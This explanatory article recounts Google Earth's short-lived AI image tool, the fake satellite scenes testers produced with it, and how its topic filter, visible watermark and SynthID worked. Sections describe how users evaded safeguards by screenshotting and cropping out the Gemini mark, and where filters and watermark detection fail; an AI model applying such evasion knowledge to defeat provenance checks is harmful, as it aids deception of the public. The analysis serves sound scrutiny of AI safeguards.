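# Google Earth's AI image tool and its withdrawal after one day

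## What happened on 30 and 31 July 2026

On Thursday 30 July 2026, Google added a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth, its map of the planet made from real pictures. Users could zoom in on any place, press the button and type a prompt describing the changes they wanted. Seconds later, an AI model produced an artificial picture of the place with those changes. Investigators and journalists used the tool to make pictures showing bomb craters, floods and a nuclear plant at real locations that had none. Google withdrew the tool on Friday 31 July.

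The withdrawal made international news because many people rely on Google Earth to check whether other pictures are genuine.

### Google Earth as a reference

Google Earth opens on a globe, which the user can turn and zoom into until individual houses fill the screen. The view combines satellite images, aerial photographs, and 3D models of buildings and terrain. Commercial satellite companies and public space programmes supply much of the satellite imagery. The program shows a single composite picture of the surface when zoomed out, according to Wikiwand's *Google Earth*. It switches to more detailed imagery as the user zooms in, and the date of that imagery varies by area.

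Google Earth's imagery is not live. A satellite or aircraft has to pass over in clear weather, and Google then has to process the picture and add it to the globe, so the view of a given street may be months or years old. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) acknowledges that the images can be old but calls them important reference material for photographs from the ground and newer images from other satellites.

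An old picture is fine for this purpose as long as the viewer knows its date. Since version 5.0, released in 2009, Google Earth has also let users view earlier imagery. Wikipedia's *Google Earth* describes a clock icon that opens a slider for stepping back through the pictures available for a spot. If the March view shows a bare field and the June view shows a row of sheds, somebody built the sheds between March and June, and anyone who claims they have stood there for ten years is wrong. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher whose article set off much of the protest in July, considers this the most important point. "Dated is the whole trick", he wrote, in a passage that jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026) reproduces. He also wrote that every frame carries a date, which is slightly overstated for the composite globe but correct for the close views that investigators use.

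His example is flight MH17, the Malaysia Airlines plane that came down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. At a press conference that month, the Russian Ministry of Defence presented satellite images related to the crash. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, compared them with dated images in Google Earth's archive and found that the landscape did not match the dates the ministry had given. If a dated image from early July shows a patch of trees already cleared, an image with those trees still standing cannot be from mid-July.

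This kind of work, called open-source investigation, involves establishing facts from publicly available material such as videos, posts and satellite images. Much of it is geolocation, which means working out where a photo or video was taken by matching what it shows to a map or satellite image.

In an invented case, an investigator wants to locate a video on X that shows smoke rising over a street, with a caption naming a town. She freezes one frame and lists the things in it that will not have moved: a flat roof with two water tanks, a kerb that bends to the left, a row of four trees and a minaret in the distance. She searches the town in Google Earth for a street with that bend and those trees, and finds two. In the frame, the minaret stands exactly behind the left-hand water tank, so she draws a straight line on the map through the minaret and the tank, knowing the camera must also lie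 on it. On the first street, the line runs through a windowless warehouse, where nobody could have filmed. On the second, it crosses the pavement opposite the trees. Another pair of objects that line up in the frame gives her a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. As a further check, she can use north on the map and the direction of a shadow to estimate the rough time of day.

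All this establishes where the camera was. To find the date, she needs something that changed, such as a building missing from one dated view and present in the next.

The last step is often to publish a Google Earth screenshot next to the video frame as proof. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* points out that human rights reports, court submissions and fact-checking newsrooms all use such screenshots. ABA Journal's *Google Earth's digital tack, used to show location, wasn't hearsay* describes an American case in which Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado said that US Border Patrol agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An agent had recorded the GPS coordinates of the arrest, and prosecutors typed them into Google Earth to get a marker on the map. A federal appeals court ruled that the marker did not fall under the rules against hearsay, which keep most second-hand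 statements out of a trial.

Fact-checkers also use Google Earth to find the real place shown in a faked image. DW did this with a supposed satellite image of smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. The oil tanks matched the layout in Google Earth, but someone had added the smoke.

Genuine images can mislead too. After reported atrocities in the Sudanese city of El-Fasher in late October 2025, a Google Earth screenshot circulated on X as supposed evidence of mass killings. GoGeomatics' *International Geospatial Digest Nov 17, 2025* (2025) lists it as a misinterpreted image. Users therefore already had to judge what Google Earth's images showed. But disputes over screenshots like this one were about the meaning of a real image, and until 30 July 2026 nobody could make a fake one inside Google Earth itself.

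### Thursday 30 July

Horowitz (2026), a product manager for Google Earth, announced in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that users could now combine the program's satellite, aerial and 3D imagery with Nano Banana 2, Google's model for making and editing pictures from written instructions. He wrote that the model "creates concepts grounded in the real world" and that users had only to zoom in, tap a button and "type whatever you want to see".

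He suggested five uses. A teacher could restore the ruins of Pompeii to show the city in 78 AD, the year before the eruption. A student could ask for an infographic about the Statue of Liberty. Architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, a homeowner could try out a lakefront cabin, and any user could turn Google's own campus into a science-fiction city. The tool was available worldwide that day, but only in the web version of Google Earth. Google's user instructions, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, offered similar ideas: a community park, a bike lane and a small solar farm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) criticized the announcement for leaving out the obvious risks.

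Objections began the same day. Evan Hill, a visual forensics investigator at the Washington Post, wondered on X how, or whether, Google had "red teamed" the idea, which means having people try to abuse a product before its release.

Van Ess posted on X that evening that he had typed one sentence into Google Earth to add refugees near the Mexican border, and had then added a nuclear plant in Iran. He asked, "What on earth is Google doing?" and linked to his article "How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran" on his site, Digital Digging. The post had more than 2.4 million views and 1,200 reposts by the time The National (2026) reported on it that Friday.

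One of Van Ess's two claims was that the tool made overhead pictures easier to fake. He granted that people could always fake them, but said that it had taken "a screenshot, a second browser tab and a little patience" that morning, as quoted by The Map Room, and only a sentence by night. This is hard to dispute. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, made the same argument to NPR. He said the tool streamlined a process that already existed, and predicted that fakes would spread further as a result.

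Van Ess also wrote that a fake from this tool "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on", so it need not look convincing by itself. He argued that what Google called a concept "grounded in the real world" is an invented thing attached to real coordinates, often in the same light and at the same angle as the real view next to it. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* made a similar argument, on the ground that people have learned to trust Google Earth. That is plausible, but whether people believe such pictures more than other AI fakes would have to be tested. The fakes also stayed out of the shared map. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* acknowledged this, but still compared the tool to a made-up-word generator in the Oxford dictionary's online edition. An investigator who opened Google Earth on Thursday night saw the same archive as on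 Wednesday, but one who received somebody else's screenshot of it now had to consider whether the tool had altered the image.

Google first responded on X, where it defended the tool and wrote, "We take misinformation seriously". Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) has the full text. Google said every image from the tool carried SynthID, its invisible watermark, so anyone unsure about a picture could use the Gemini app or Lens in Google Search to check whether AI had made it. Google also said it would "prevent image creation on harmful topics" and was "continually updating our protections".

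NPR reports that Google posted this on Thursday, but the copy in PC Gamer's article is dated Friday. Time zones probably explain the difference. PC Gamer's writer edits the site's UK coverage, and when it is 7 pm on Thursday in New York, it is midnight in Britain. If so, Google responded on Thursday evening, American time, within hours of the first complaints.

### Friday 31 July

Several newsrooms put the reply to the test. Joseph Cox of the technology site 404 Media made fake images, including one of a blast crater in Los Angeles, and published the results in *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*. His colleague Jason Koebler was sharing an article from the site by 16:04 UTC, just after noon in New York. NPR, The National and the news agency AFP also made fakes with the tool. AFP did so on the Friday, after Google had given assurances about harmful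 topics.

Two organisations that depend on satellite images asked Google to reverse course. Ross Burley, executive director of the London-based Centre for Information Resilience, told AFP, "I cannot stress how irresponsible this is". GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies footage from wars, wrote on X that people were already using the tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools. It argued that spreading false information was the tool's "primary, and perhaps only, practical use".

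The first half of that statement is a useful observation because it concerns people other than journalists running tests. The second half is surely an exaggeration, since an architect with a client and an empty lot has a practical use for such a picture. Google soon mentioned "geospatial professionals" who had found the tool useful, but it didn't name any. Neither Google nor GeoConfirmed's post gave numbers, so nobody outside Google could tell how the two kinds of use compared.

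Google then backed down, announcing on X that it was "rolling back this feature" while it worked on "stronger guardrails", meaning technical limits to stop harmful use. It said people had shared screenshots of generated images that "appear to violate our policies". Google also added the statement to Horowitz's original post. Android Authority's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026) noted that Google had not specified the violations or what the new guardrails would block. By the time AFP issued the updated story that The Straits Times published as *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), the button had gone from Google Earth.

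### How long the tool was available

Reports differ on how soon Google withdrew the tool. Engadget reported that the rollback came less than a day after the announcement, while Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, put it at a day. The BBC reported "less than 48 hours", according to the summary in Politis' *BBC*. BOOM wrote "under 48 hours" in its text and "48-hour AI disaster" in its subtitle.

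Google most likely announced the rollback between 10 and 11 am Pacific time on Friday (17:00 to 18:00 UTC). PC Gamer added the news to its article in an update marked 11 am Pacific time, and NPR's update followed at 2:15 pm New York time (18:15 UTC). At 17:01 UTC, the headline of Combs (2026), *Google Earth AI controversy*, was still about Google responding to concerns and didn't mention a withdrawal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Launches New Satellite Image AI Tool, Alarming Researchers* (2026) ran AFP's launch story as late as 17:34 UTC, but a newspaper reprinting agency copy can easily be half an hour behind.

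The launch time is less certain because Horowitz's post gives a date but no time. If that date is in California time, the tool launched no earlier than midnight at the start of Thursday, at most 35 hours before the rollback. A 9 am launch would make the gap about 26 hours. Van Ess's use of "tonight" gives a rough latest time for the launch. If he wrote it in the Netherlands before midnight, the tool was already working by 3 pm in California, at least 19 hours before Google withdrew it.

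The tool was therefore available for about a day. "Under 48 hours" is also true, but it wrongly suggests that the tool lasted two days. "Less than a day" may be accurate too, but only if Google launched the tool after ten or eleven on Thursday morning. The button may have stayed up briefly after the withdrawal was announced. AFP's report that it was gone appeared on The Straits Times' site at 5:40 pm New York time, less than 39 hours after the earliest possible launch.

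## How the tool made images and what it refused

Users began with a Google Earth project, a saved map to which people add their own places and notes. Google's instructions told them to open or create one and click "Create image" in the toolbar. Google Earth then captured the part of the map on the screen as the base image, which Nano Banana 2 would change. The user typed a prompt describing the changes, clicked again and waited for the new image.

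The tool gave PC Gamer's writer a picture in seconds, while Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* gives a typical time of a minute. Forward and back buttons let the user compare the result with the real view. If the result looked wrong, the user could click "Refine image" and type another prompt. "Save to Project" attached the picture to a placemark, Google Earth's name for a pin on the map, and stored the camera position so that the user could return to the same angle. Google offered no way to download the picture directly, but the user could take a screenshot instead.

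The image tool produced a separate flat picture, not a Google Earth layer, which sits on the globe and can be switched on and off. Some news reports nevertheless describe the AI scene as a layer on top of the real imagery. Hong wrote that users could "overlay" scenes, and The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* describes the tool similarly.

Google's instructions also restrict the base image to "overhead imagery", which presumably rules out Street View, Google's photographs taken from the road. But the view could be angled. PhoneArena's *Want to see Lady Liberty riding the Sphinx?* advised readers to switch to the 3D view first, and Google's Pompeii example ended as a street scene. So some of the pictures the press called fake satellite images would have looked more like photographs from a drone or a low aircraft.

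### Editing a real picture

If a user asks an image model that works from text alone for a nuclear plant in an Iranian valley, it generates a fictional valley along with the plant. The hills may look right for Iran, but an investigator would not find them on a map.

An editing model receives a picture and a written instruction. Software turns both into long lists of numbers, and the model produces a new picture that has to fit both. Developers commonly train such models on sets that contain a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. For example, a set might contain a street with a red car, an instruction to make the car blue, and the same street with a blue car. Since most of the picture stays the same in most sets, the model learns to reproduce the parts that the instruction doesn't cover. Hong compares the result to Photoshop because the user can add, remove or alter objects and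 keep the rest.

That is why the real scene's angle and surroundings carry over. The roads, hills and roofs of the base image reappear in the same positions, which sets the viewpoint, and a cooling tower drawn from any other angle would clash with them. The light carries over because the model has learned from many pictures that the shadows in a scene point the same way. If the real roofs cast shadows to the left, the new tower usually does too, without the model needing to calculate where the sun was.

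Van Ess wrote that the fakes "often" matched the real view, in a passage reproduced in The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026). BOOM's account left out "often". Van Ess's wording is safer because Google itself lists weaknesses that would spoil the match.

Nano Banana 2 is the popular name for the model Google officially calls Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It accepts text and pictures together. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* gives a maximum of 14 pictures per prompt, though the Google Earth tool's instructions mention only one, the captured view. Google DeepMind also published a model card, a short document about the model's abilities, tests and limits. The card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists weaknesses including occasional confusion about positions such as left and right, and limited ability in "3D reasoning and factuality". Small text often comes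 out blurry.

The card also includes results from tests in which people compared competing models' pictures side by side and chose the better one. Google turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In editing objects and environments, the category closest to putting a building in a landscape, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,018 and the original Nano Banana scored 945. On the usual Elo scale, a 73-point gap means that people would prefer the newer model's picture about 60% of the time. Nano Banana Pro, an earlier and larger Google model, scored slightly higher, at 1,042. These scores show that Nano Banana 2 is good at ordinary edits, but they don't measure how well it imitates satellite images, which the card doesn't mention.

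Google has disclosed much less about how the model worked inside Google Earth. The card doesn't explain how the model uses an input picture, so the account above describes editing models in general. Google also hasn't explained what Google Earth sent along with the base image. It could have included the coordinates, place name, camera height or imagery date, or sent only the pixels.

Horowitz wrote that for an infographic, Gemini would look up historical facts "behind the scenes" and Nano Banana would then draw the graphic, so at least one other step came between the prompt and the picture. But his sample prompt names the Statue of Liberty, so it would have worked without coordinates. According to *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, Google's page for outside developers, their version of the model can look things up in Google Search but not in Google Maps. Google may have given its own product a connection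 that it doesn't sell to others.

Following the documents further reveals little. For the training data, Google DeepMind refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Flash, on which Nano Banana 2 is based. For known limitations and safety policies, Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google Earth's public release notes list changes as small as a new search filter but not the image tool, and the entry for 30 July is about a map layer of surface water.

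### Intended uses, limits and prices

Horowitz's suggestions, such as Pompeii and the lakefront cabin, share an advantage. The user starts from an actual place instead of an empty text box, as Android Authority's *This new Google Earth feature will change how you explore the world* (2026) explained on launch day. A resident who wants to know how a square would look with wider pavements gets a picture of that square. PhoneArena pointed out that professionals already make such pictures with complicated 3D software and charge a lot for them.

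Realism was the selling point for several of these uses. Horowitz asked for a "hyper-realistic view" in his sample prompt for Pompeii and promised a "photorealistic rendering" of the cabin. An architect trying to impress a client and a forger trying to fool a newsroom both need a new building to look as if it belongs there, so Google could hardly improve the tool for architects without also improving it for forgers.

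Engadget's *Nano Banana image generation comes to Google Earth* doubted that the Pompeii picture was very realistic, and added that everything in it was basically a guess because there were no satellite cameras 2,000 years ago. A teacher could still use such a picture if the class knew it was a guess.

Sources disagree about how many images a user could make and what they cost. BOOM wrote that there was "no paid tier". PhoneArena reported that the free plan allowed three images but did not say over what period. PC Gamer wrote that ordinary users could make a couple of images a day and that more would cost $75 to $150 a month. An Axios reporter described making several fakes "all for free" (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

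The dollar figures are real prices, but Google set them before the tool existed. A May 2026 copy of Google's page on Google Earth plans lists a free Standard plan, Professional at $75 per user per month and Professional Advanced at $150. Neither that page nor Google's August comparison of the plans covers image generation. PC Gamer's writer either saw a message in the tool offering more images to paying customers or assumed that the existing plans would work that way. Most likely, anybody could make a small number of images for free, and a paid plan raised the limit. In that case, BOOM was wrong only if it meant that paying bought nothing extra.

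PC Gamer found the limit somewhat reassuring, but seems optimistic in thinking that casual trolls would run out of attempts before they had a convincing picture. AFP made at least seven fakes on the Friday, more than either reported limit, so its reporters had several accounts or a paid plan, or the limit was looser than reported. New Google Cloud customers could also get a 90-day trial with $300 of credit, enough for three months of the Professional plan. The same model was available in the Gemini app, where Google's limits in May allowed up to 20 free images a day.

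Android Authority's launch article appeared at 8:30 am New York time on Thursday, so Google announced the tool more than 28 hours before it announced the withdrawal. Some users may have had the tool for less time, because the article said they could begin once it reached their account.

### How a topic filter works

Google's main answer to its critics, apart from the watermark, was that it blocked harmful topics. A company can do this at several points.

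An image tool can first check the prompt. A crude filter compares it with a list of forbidden words, but a ban on "crater" would stop a geography teacher from asking about Crater Lake in Oregon. Most companies therefore use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as violence. The tool refuses if the score is above a threshold. A company can also train the image model itself to decline some requests. Finally, a second classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it and catch gory images produced from innocent-sounding prompts.

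The company will make mistakes wherever it sets the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people use such a tool and 20 of them are forgers. A strict setting might stop 18 of the forgers but also 49 of the 980 honest users, so nearly three-quarters of the people it turns away have done nothing wrong. A loose setting might stop only 10 forgers, but also only 5 honest users. A company that has just launched a "fun" tool has an obvious reason to prefer the loose setting.

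Google uses layers of this kind. In the model card, Google DeepMind lists filtering of the training data, several stages of training that include feedback from people and automated critics, and safety filters in the finished products. It doesn't describe how those filters work or what their thresholds are, and Google has published nothing about the filter in Google Earth.

The card lists kinds of content that Google wants its models to avoid, including sexual abuse of children, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, bad medical advice and "dangerous content", such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for harmful activities. Faked events are not on the list. The card introduces the list with the word "including", so it may not be complete, but a picture of a nuclear plant in a desert breaks none of the rules it names, and a picture of a bomb crater with no people in it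 probably doesn't either. A filter built for that list could have worked as Google designed it and still let both pictures through.

Tech Brew fairly complained that it was unclear what Google counted as a harmful topic. This makes the tests harder to interpret, because when the tool produces a fake bomb crater, an outsider can't tell whether a rule against it failed or Google had no such rule.

### What the testers made

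The table lists the scenes that named testers reported making. Van Ess gave his list to NPR. FlowingData quotes 404 Media's list, and The Next Web and BOOM describe the pictures made by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team.

| Tester | Scenes the tool produced |
|---|---|
| Van Ess | Refugees at the Mexican border; a nuclear plant in Iran; a fatal crash in an Amsterdam street; a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza |
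| AFP | An explosion in Paris; a nuclear site in Iran; a bomb crater in Russia; an Islamic State training ground in Syria; floods across Bangladesh; a migrant caravan at the US-Mexico border; a suspicious warehouse holding vans in the US state of Georgia |
| NPR | A fire on Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal; a flood around the US Capitol |
| BBC Verify | A collapsed Eiffel Tower; a sinkhole swallowing the Great Pyramid of Giza; Russian tanks in Kyiv |
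| 404 Media | Skyscrapers in a rural area; a homeless encampment in Los Angeles; a bomb crater in Los Angeles; protesters outside Google's offices |
| Federation of American Scientists | A Russian missile silo beside a real one |
| Axios | Missile sites in Iran; a cratered American air base |
| Tech Brew | A nuclear plant in Iran |
| PC Gamer | Tanks and troops in a street near the writer's home; an asteroid approaching the Earth |

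The tool made images of a broad range of subjects and places. Engadget had asked at launch whether it would work anywhere or only at famous sites, and it worked on rural land and on a street near a journalist's home.

The title of Van Ess's article mentioned his Iranian nuclear plant, so it was the one example that Google could not have missed. Yet on Friday, after Google's reply, AFP and Tech Brew both used the tool to make images of Iranian nuclear sites. Google had had less than a day to react and may have had no quick way to block the subject, or it may not have considered the subject harmful.

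The table can't show how often the tool refused prompts. Journalists who test a safeguard usually publish what got through, and none of these testers gave a count of attempts and refusals. Van Ess came closest when he told NPR, "Nothing was refused", after listing four scenes. But four successes are weak evidence about the refusal rate, because a filter that blocked half of all such prompts at random would still let all four through one time in 16.

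The tool had some kind of filter. According to both BOOM and Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026), BBC Verify found that it blocked some requests and allowed others for similar scenes. This suggests that the tool had "very few guardrails", as the Federation of American Scientists judged, rather than none.

Some of the pictures were bad. When PC Gamer's writer asked for tanks in a street near his home, some of the tanks were as large as buildings. He also doubted anyone would believe his picture of an asteroid. PhoneArena's writer had the tool recreate the Battle of Gettysburg at General Lee's headquarters, and guessed that the result was "wildly inaccurate".

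The giant tanks make sense if Google Earth gave the model only the captured picture. If a house ten metres wide takes up 40 pixels, each pixel covers 25 centimetres, and a tank with a hull eight metres long should be 32 pixels long. A person who knows roughly how big tanks and houses are can get this about right without arithmetic. The model has to judge the size from the surroundings, which is the kind of 3D reasoning that Google DeepMind lists as a weakness.

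The fake missile silo was much easier to generate. From above, a silo is a fairly simple shape in a clearing, and the base image already contained a real one, which probably gave the model a pattern for the size and colour. The Federation published the two side by side and asked readers which was which. PC Gamer's writer complained about the tanks he generated but found Van Ess's refugees "troublingly real".

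Nobody properly tested how convincing the fakes were. The Next Web called them "indistinguishable at a glance" and PC Gamer thought its own fake was poor, but both views are impressions. A proper test would involve showing people a mix of real views and the tool's pictures, without telling them which were which, and counting their mistakes. Google withdrew the tool before anyone could do that. The published pictures are also probably better than average, because a journalist who wants to warn readers will choose a convincing one. But a forger would choose in the same way, so the average matters less than how many attempts a good fake takes.

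### Can rules about content solve the problem?

If the "stronger guardrails" that Google promised mean a stricter topic filter, they would screen for the wrong thing. The filter would judge pictures by their subject, but a picture of a crater or a power plant harms nobody until someone presents it as real.

Google's own examples support the objection. Its instructions suggest asking for a small solar farm on a hillside, and it is hard to write a rule about images that allows a solar farm in Spain but forbids a nuclear plant in Iran. 404 Media's skyscrapers on rural land are much like Horowitz's shopping district on an empty lot. Horowitz also asked for Pompeii in 78 AD, and a teacher could have a good reason to ask for the city in 79 AD, during the eruption of Vesuvius, even though the image would show a disaster. PhoneArena's image of Gettysburg and BBC Verify's image of tanks in Kyiv both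 placed military scenes in real locations, but only the Kyiv image is likely to alarm anybody.

False images that look harmless are even harder to filter. No sensible filter would have blocked the false school labels that GeoConfirmed reported. The Federation of American Scientists imagined a government that had bombed a school and published a picture of it undamaged. Van Ess made the same point with a hospital, which a faction might want to show as flattened or intact, depending on who held it. A filter that looked for destruction might block the flattened hospital, but it would allow the intact hospital, the undamaged school and the relabelled buildings.

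A filter that blocked every picture of war or disaster, without error, would have stopped about two-thirds of the testers' fakes. By a rough sorting, 17 of the 26 scenes in the table show weapons, military forces, damage or disasters. The other nine are three nuclear sites, two crowds of refugees or migrants, a warehouse, some skyscrapers, a homeless encampment and a protest. The filter would also have blocked the Gettysburg image, and it would have prevented town planners from showing residents what a flood would do to their street.

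Content rules that stop two-thirds of the scenes are still useful. The scenes they would stop include most of those likely to cause immediate panic, such as an explosion in Paris. A fake image of a warehouse in Georgia would alarm people only if a story accompanied it.

Unlike an ordinary image generator, Google Earth also has access to the location the user is viewing, so Google could write rules that combine subject and location. For example, the tool could refuse to show bomb damage in Gaza or Ukraine but allow it at Gettysburg. Such a rule would restrict honest users less than a worldwide ban. It would still allow the image of the undamaged school, and it would have blocked the craters in Los Angeles only if Google were willing to forbid them in every city where people live now.

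These pictures can do harm even when no one passes them off as real. BOOM quotes the investigative journalist Ben Heubl, who suggested typing in the address of your workplace and asking for the aftermath of a drone attack. Sending that picture to a colleague as a threat would do harm even if the colleague knew it was artificial. Harassment is on Google's list of content to avoid, but the picture would look like one of any other damaged building, and the filter would have no information about who was going to receive it.

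Deceptive images are hard to filter mainly because the filter runs before anyone has written a caption. It can examine the prompt, the base image and the result, but the caption comes later and may be written by someone other than the person who made the picture. Someone with no intent to deceive could make a picture of a flooded Capitol and post it labeled as a joke, and a stranger could then repost it without the label.

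Google's written policy prohibits users from engaging in "misinformation, misrepresentation or misleading activities", AFP reported. The policy covers such misuse better than the tool's filter could, because people usually mislead others with a picture after it has left the tool.

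## Watermarks, labels and screenshots

Google also had safeguards for the finished picture. It banned downloads and sharing outside Google Earth, and its instructions promised that every image would carry a visible watermark and an invisible one, SynthID. Horowitz mentioned none of this in his launch post, so people who knew the tool only from that post had no reason to look for a watermark.

### Was there a visible watermark?

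Reports conflict on whether the images had a visible watermark. Hong wrote a week after the withdrawal that the tool had used only digital watermarks, so people would not immediately notice that AI had made the pictures. But Tech Brew reported that every image had a Gemini watermark that was easy to crop out. Google told Hong and Axios that the images "were watermarked as AI generated", which fits either account.

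Tech Brew is probably right, because its writer used the tool while it was available and its report matches Google's own instructions. By the time Hong's article appeared on 7 August, nobody could make a new image to check. Hong may also have seen only cropped pictures.

If cropping removed the mark easily, it was presumably near an edge. A mark across the middle would have been much harder to remove, but it would have spoiled the picture for an architect showing it to a client.

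### How a screenshot gets around the export ban

Google Earth has to send a picture to the user's browser to display it, and the computer's operating system can copy anything on the screen into a new image file. In a few seconds and with no skill, the user can take a screenshot, crop out the toolbar and the strip with the Gemini mark, and have an ordinary picture to post anywhere.

The export ban therefore did little to stop forgers, and Google complained about shared screenshots when it withdrew the tool. The ban inconvenienced honest users, since the architect would also have needed a screenshot to put the picture in a presentation.

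An image file can carry Content Credentials, a signed record of the picture's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, developed the standard. Each company whose software edits the file adds to the record and signs it cryptographically. If somebody later changes the picture without properly updating the record, the signature no longer matches, and software that checks it reports an error. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini app, says the record can show which company signed it and whether AI was involved. Real photographs can also have credentials, so a satellite company could sign a genuine image before releasing it.

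Provenance credentials are stored in the file alongside the picture, so they are lost in a screenshot, which is a new file containing only what was on the screen. By forbidding downloads, Google left users to export images by screenshot. An official download with credentials attached would have given honest users a labelled file, though forgers would still have taken screenshots.

Hong warned that a screenshot would not include the original's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. A screenshot loses Content Credentials but keeps SynthID, which is in the pixels that the screenshot copies.

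### How SynthID works

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain the system they built at Google DeepMind. It has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder marks a finished picture by slightly changing its pixels. The decoder gives any picture a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked the picture and low if it hasn't.

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. In a simplified example, the encoder might raise the green value of one pixel from 118 to 119 and lower its neighbour's by one. Nobody could see either change, but a picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high has more than 260,000 pixels, enough for the decoder to detect a faint pattern spread across them.

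The encoder runs after the image model has finished, so Google can use the same system for all its image models, including future ones. The system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper.

The developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software alters it in some ordinary way, such as by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to recognise the mark anyway. It also has to give a low score to altered pictures that have no mark. In simplified notation, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

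ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original picture, *f(x)* is the marked copy and τ is a random alteration. The penalty ℓ is large when the decoder gives the wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The part of the sum containing *f(x)* therefore measures missed marks, and the part with the plain *x* measures false alarms. The final condition limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked copy to a small amount, ε.

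A larger ε would allow a stronger mark that survives rougher treatment, but people might start to see it. To check whether the mark was visible, the developers showed colleagues the marked and unmarked copies side by side and asked which was which. They wanted between 40% and 60% of the answers to be right, about what guessing would achieve.

SynthID can also hide a short message in the picture. The version that Google offers to partner companies holds 136 bits, enough to record which model or customer produced an image. But Google's help page only describes checking whether Google's AI made or edited something. An investigator who found a mark in a suspicious satellite image might not learn whether it came from Google Earth or the Gemini app.

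Hong called SynthID "cryptographic", which could be misleading. A cryptographic signature either matches or doesn't, whereas SynthID's decoder produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as watermarked.

### Choosing the threshold

Gowal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by comparison with pictures known to be unmarked. The developers run a large set of these pictures through the decoder and keep the scores. When a new picture arrives, the system counts how many of the unmarked pictures scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by one more than the number of pictures in the set.

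Suppose the set has 9,999 unmarked pictures and four of them scored at least as high as the new one. The result is 5 divided by 10,000, or 0.05%, so an unmarked picture would score this high about once in 2,000 times. If the developers accept a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system reports a mark. If 40 had scored at least as high, the result would be 0.41% and the system would not report one.

As with a topic filter, a stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more of the faint watermarks in pictures that people have cropped and compressed several times. The developers can soften this trade-off by letting the system decline to answer when the score is ambiguous, though that doesn't help somebody who needs an answer.

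At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that checked a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. The paper uses that rate for its tests but doesn't give the rate Google uses in Gemini.

Google's help page lists two common reasons for an unclear result, and both could affect satellite images. The picture may have too little detail to watermark, which might apply to open sea or bare desert, or the edit may be too small. The false school labels that GeoConfirmed reported changed very little of the scene, so they might have been too small. But the tool returned a whole new picture even for a small edit, and if the encoder marked all of it, the size of the edit might not have mattered.

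### Which changes the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version, SynthID-O, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection researchers often use to test image software. They applied 30 common alterations, including rotation, flips, brightness changes, noise, photo filters and added text or logos. They chose the strength of each alteration at random from a range in one set of tests and used the most severe setting in another. The table gives the share of marked pictures that the decoder recognised at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

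| Alteration | Random strength | Most severe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Added text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Position and shape | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Several alterations combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All 30 alterations | 99.98% | 99.72% |

SynthID-O still recognised about 98% of its marks under the combined alterations, which are the most similar to a screenshot that someone has cropped, resized and compressed. The best competing system recognised about 83% of its own marks across all the alterations at the most severe setting.

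The results make it likely that the mark in a Google Earth picture would survive a screenshot, but Google's own researchers ran the tests on a version of SynthID made for other companies, using ImageNet, which consists mostly of everyday photographs. Nobody has published the same test on pictures from the tool.

Two fake images from earlier in 2026 also carried a readable SynthID watermark. In July, a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as screenshots, and The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the mark was still readable. AFP had already found SynthID in a fake satellite image from the war in Iran, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The image supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted outline of an aircraft instead of a real one.

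Google says on its help page that the watermark will "usually" survive resizing, recolouring and compression, but that many alterations together may make it undetectable. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately remove invisible watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

### Checks on the Google Earth fakes

Van Ess and BBC Verify both reported that Google's checks had failed on pictures from the new tool. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that researchers had "quickly" disproved Google's assurance that anyone could check an image with Gemini or Lens. That conclusion goes further than the published evidence supports, because the results depend heavily on which files the researchers tested.

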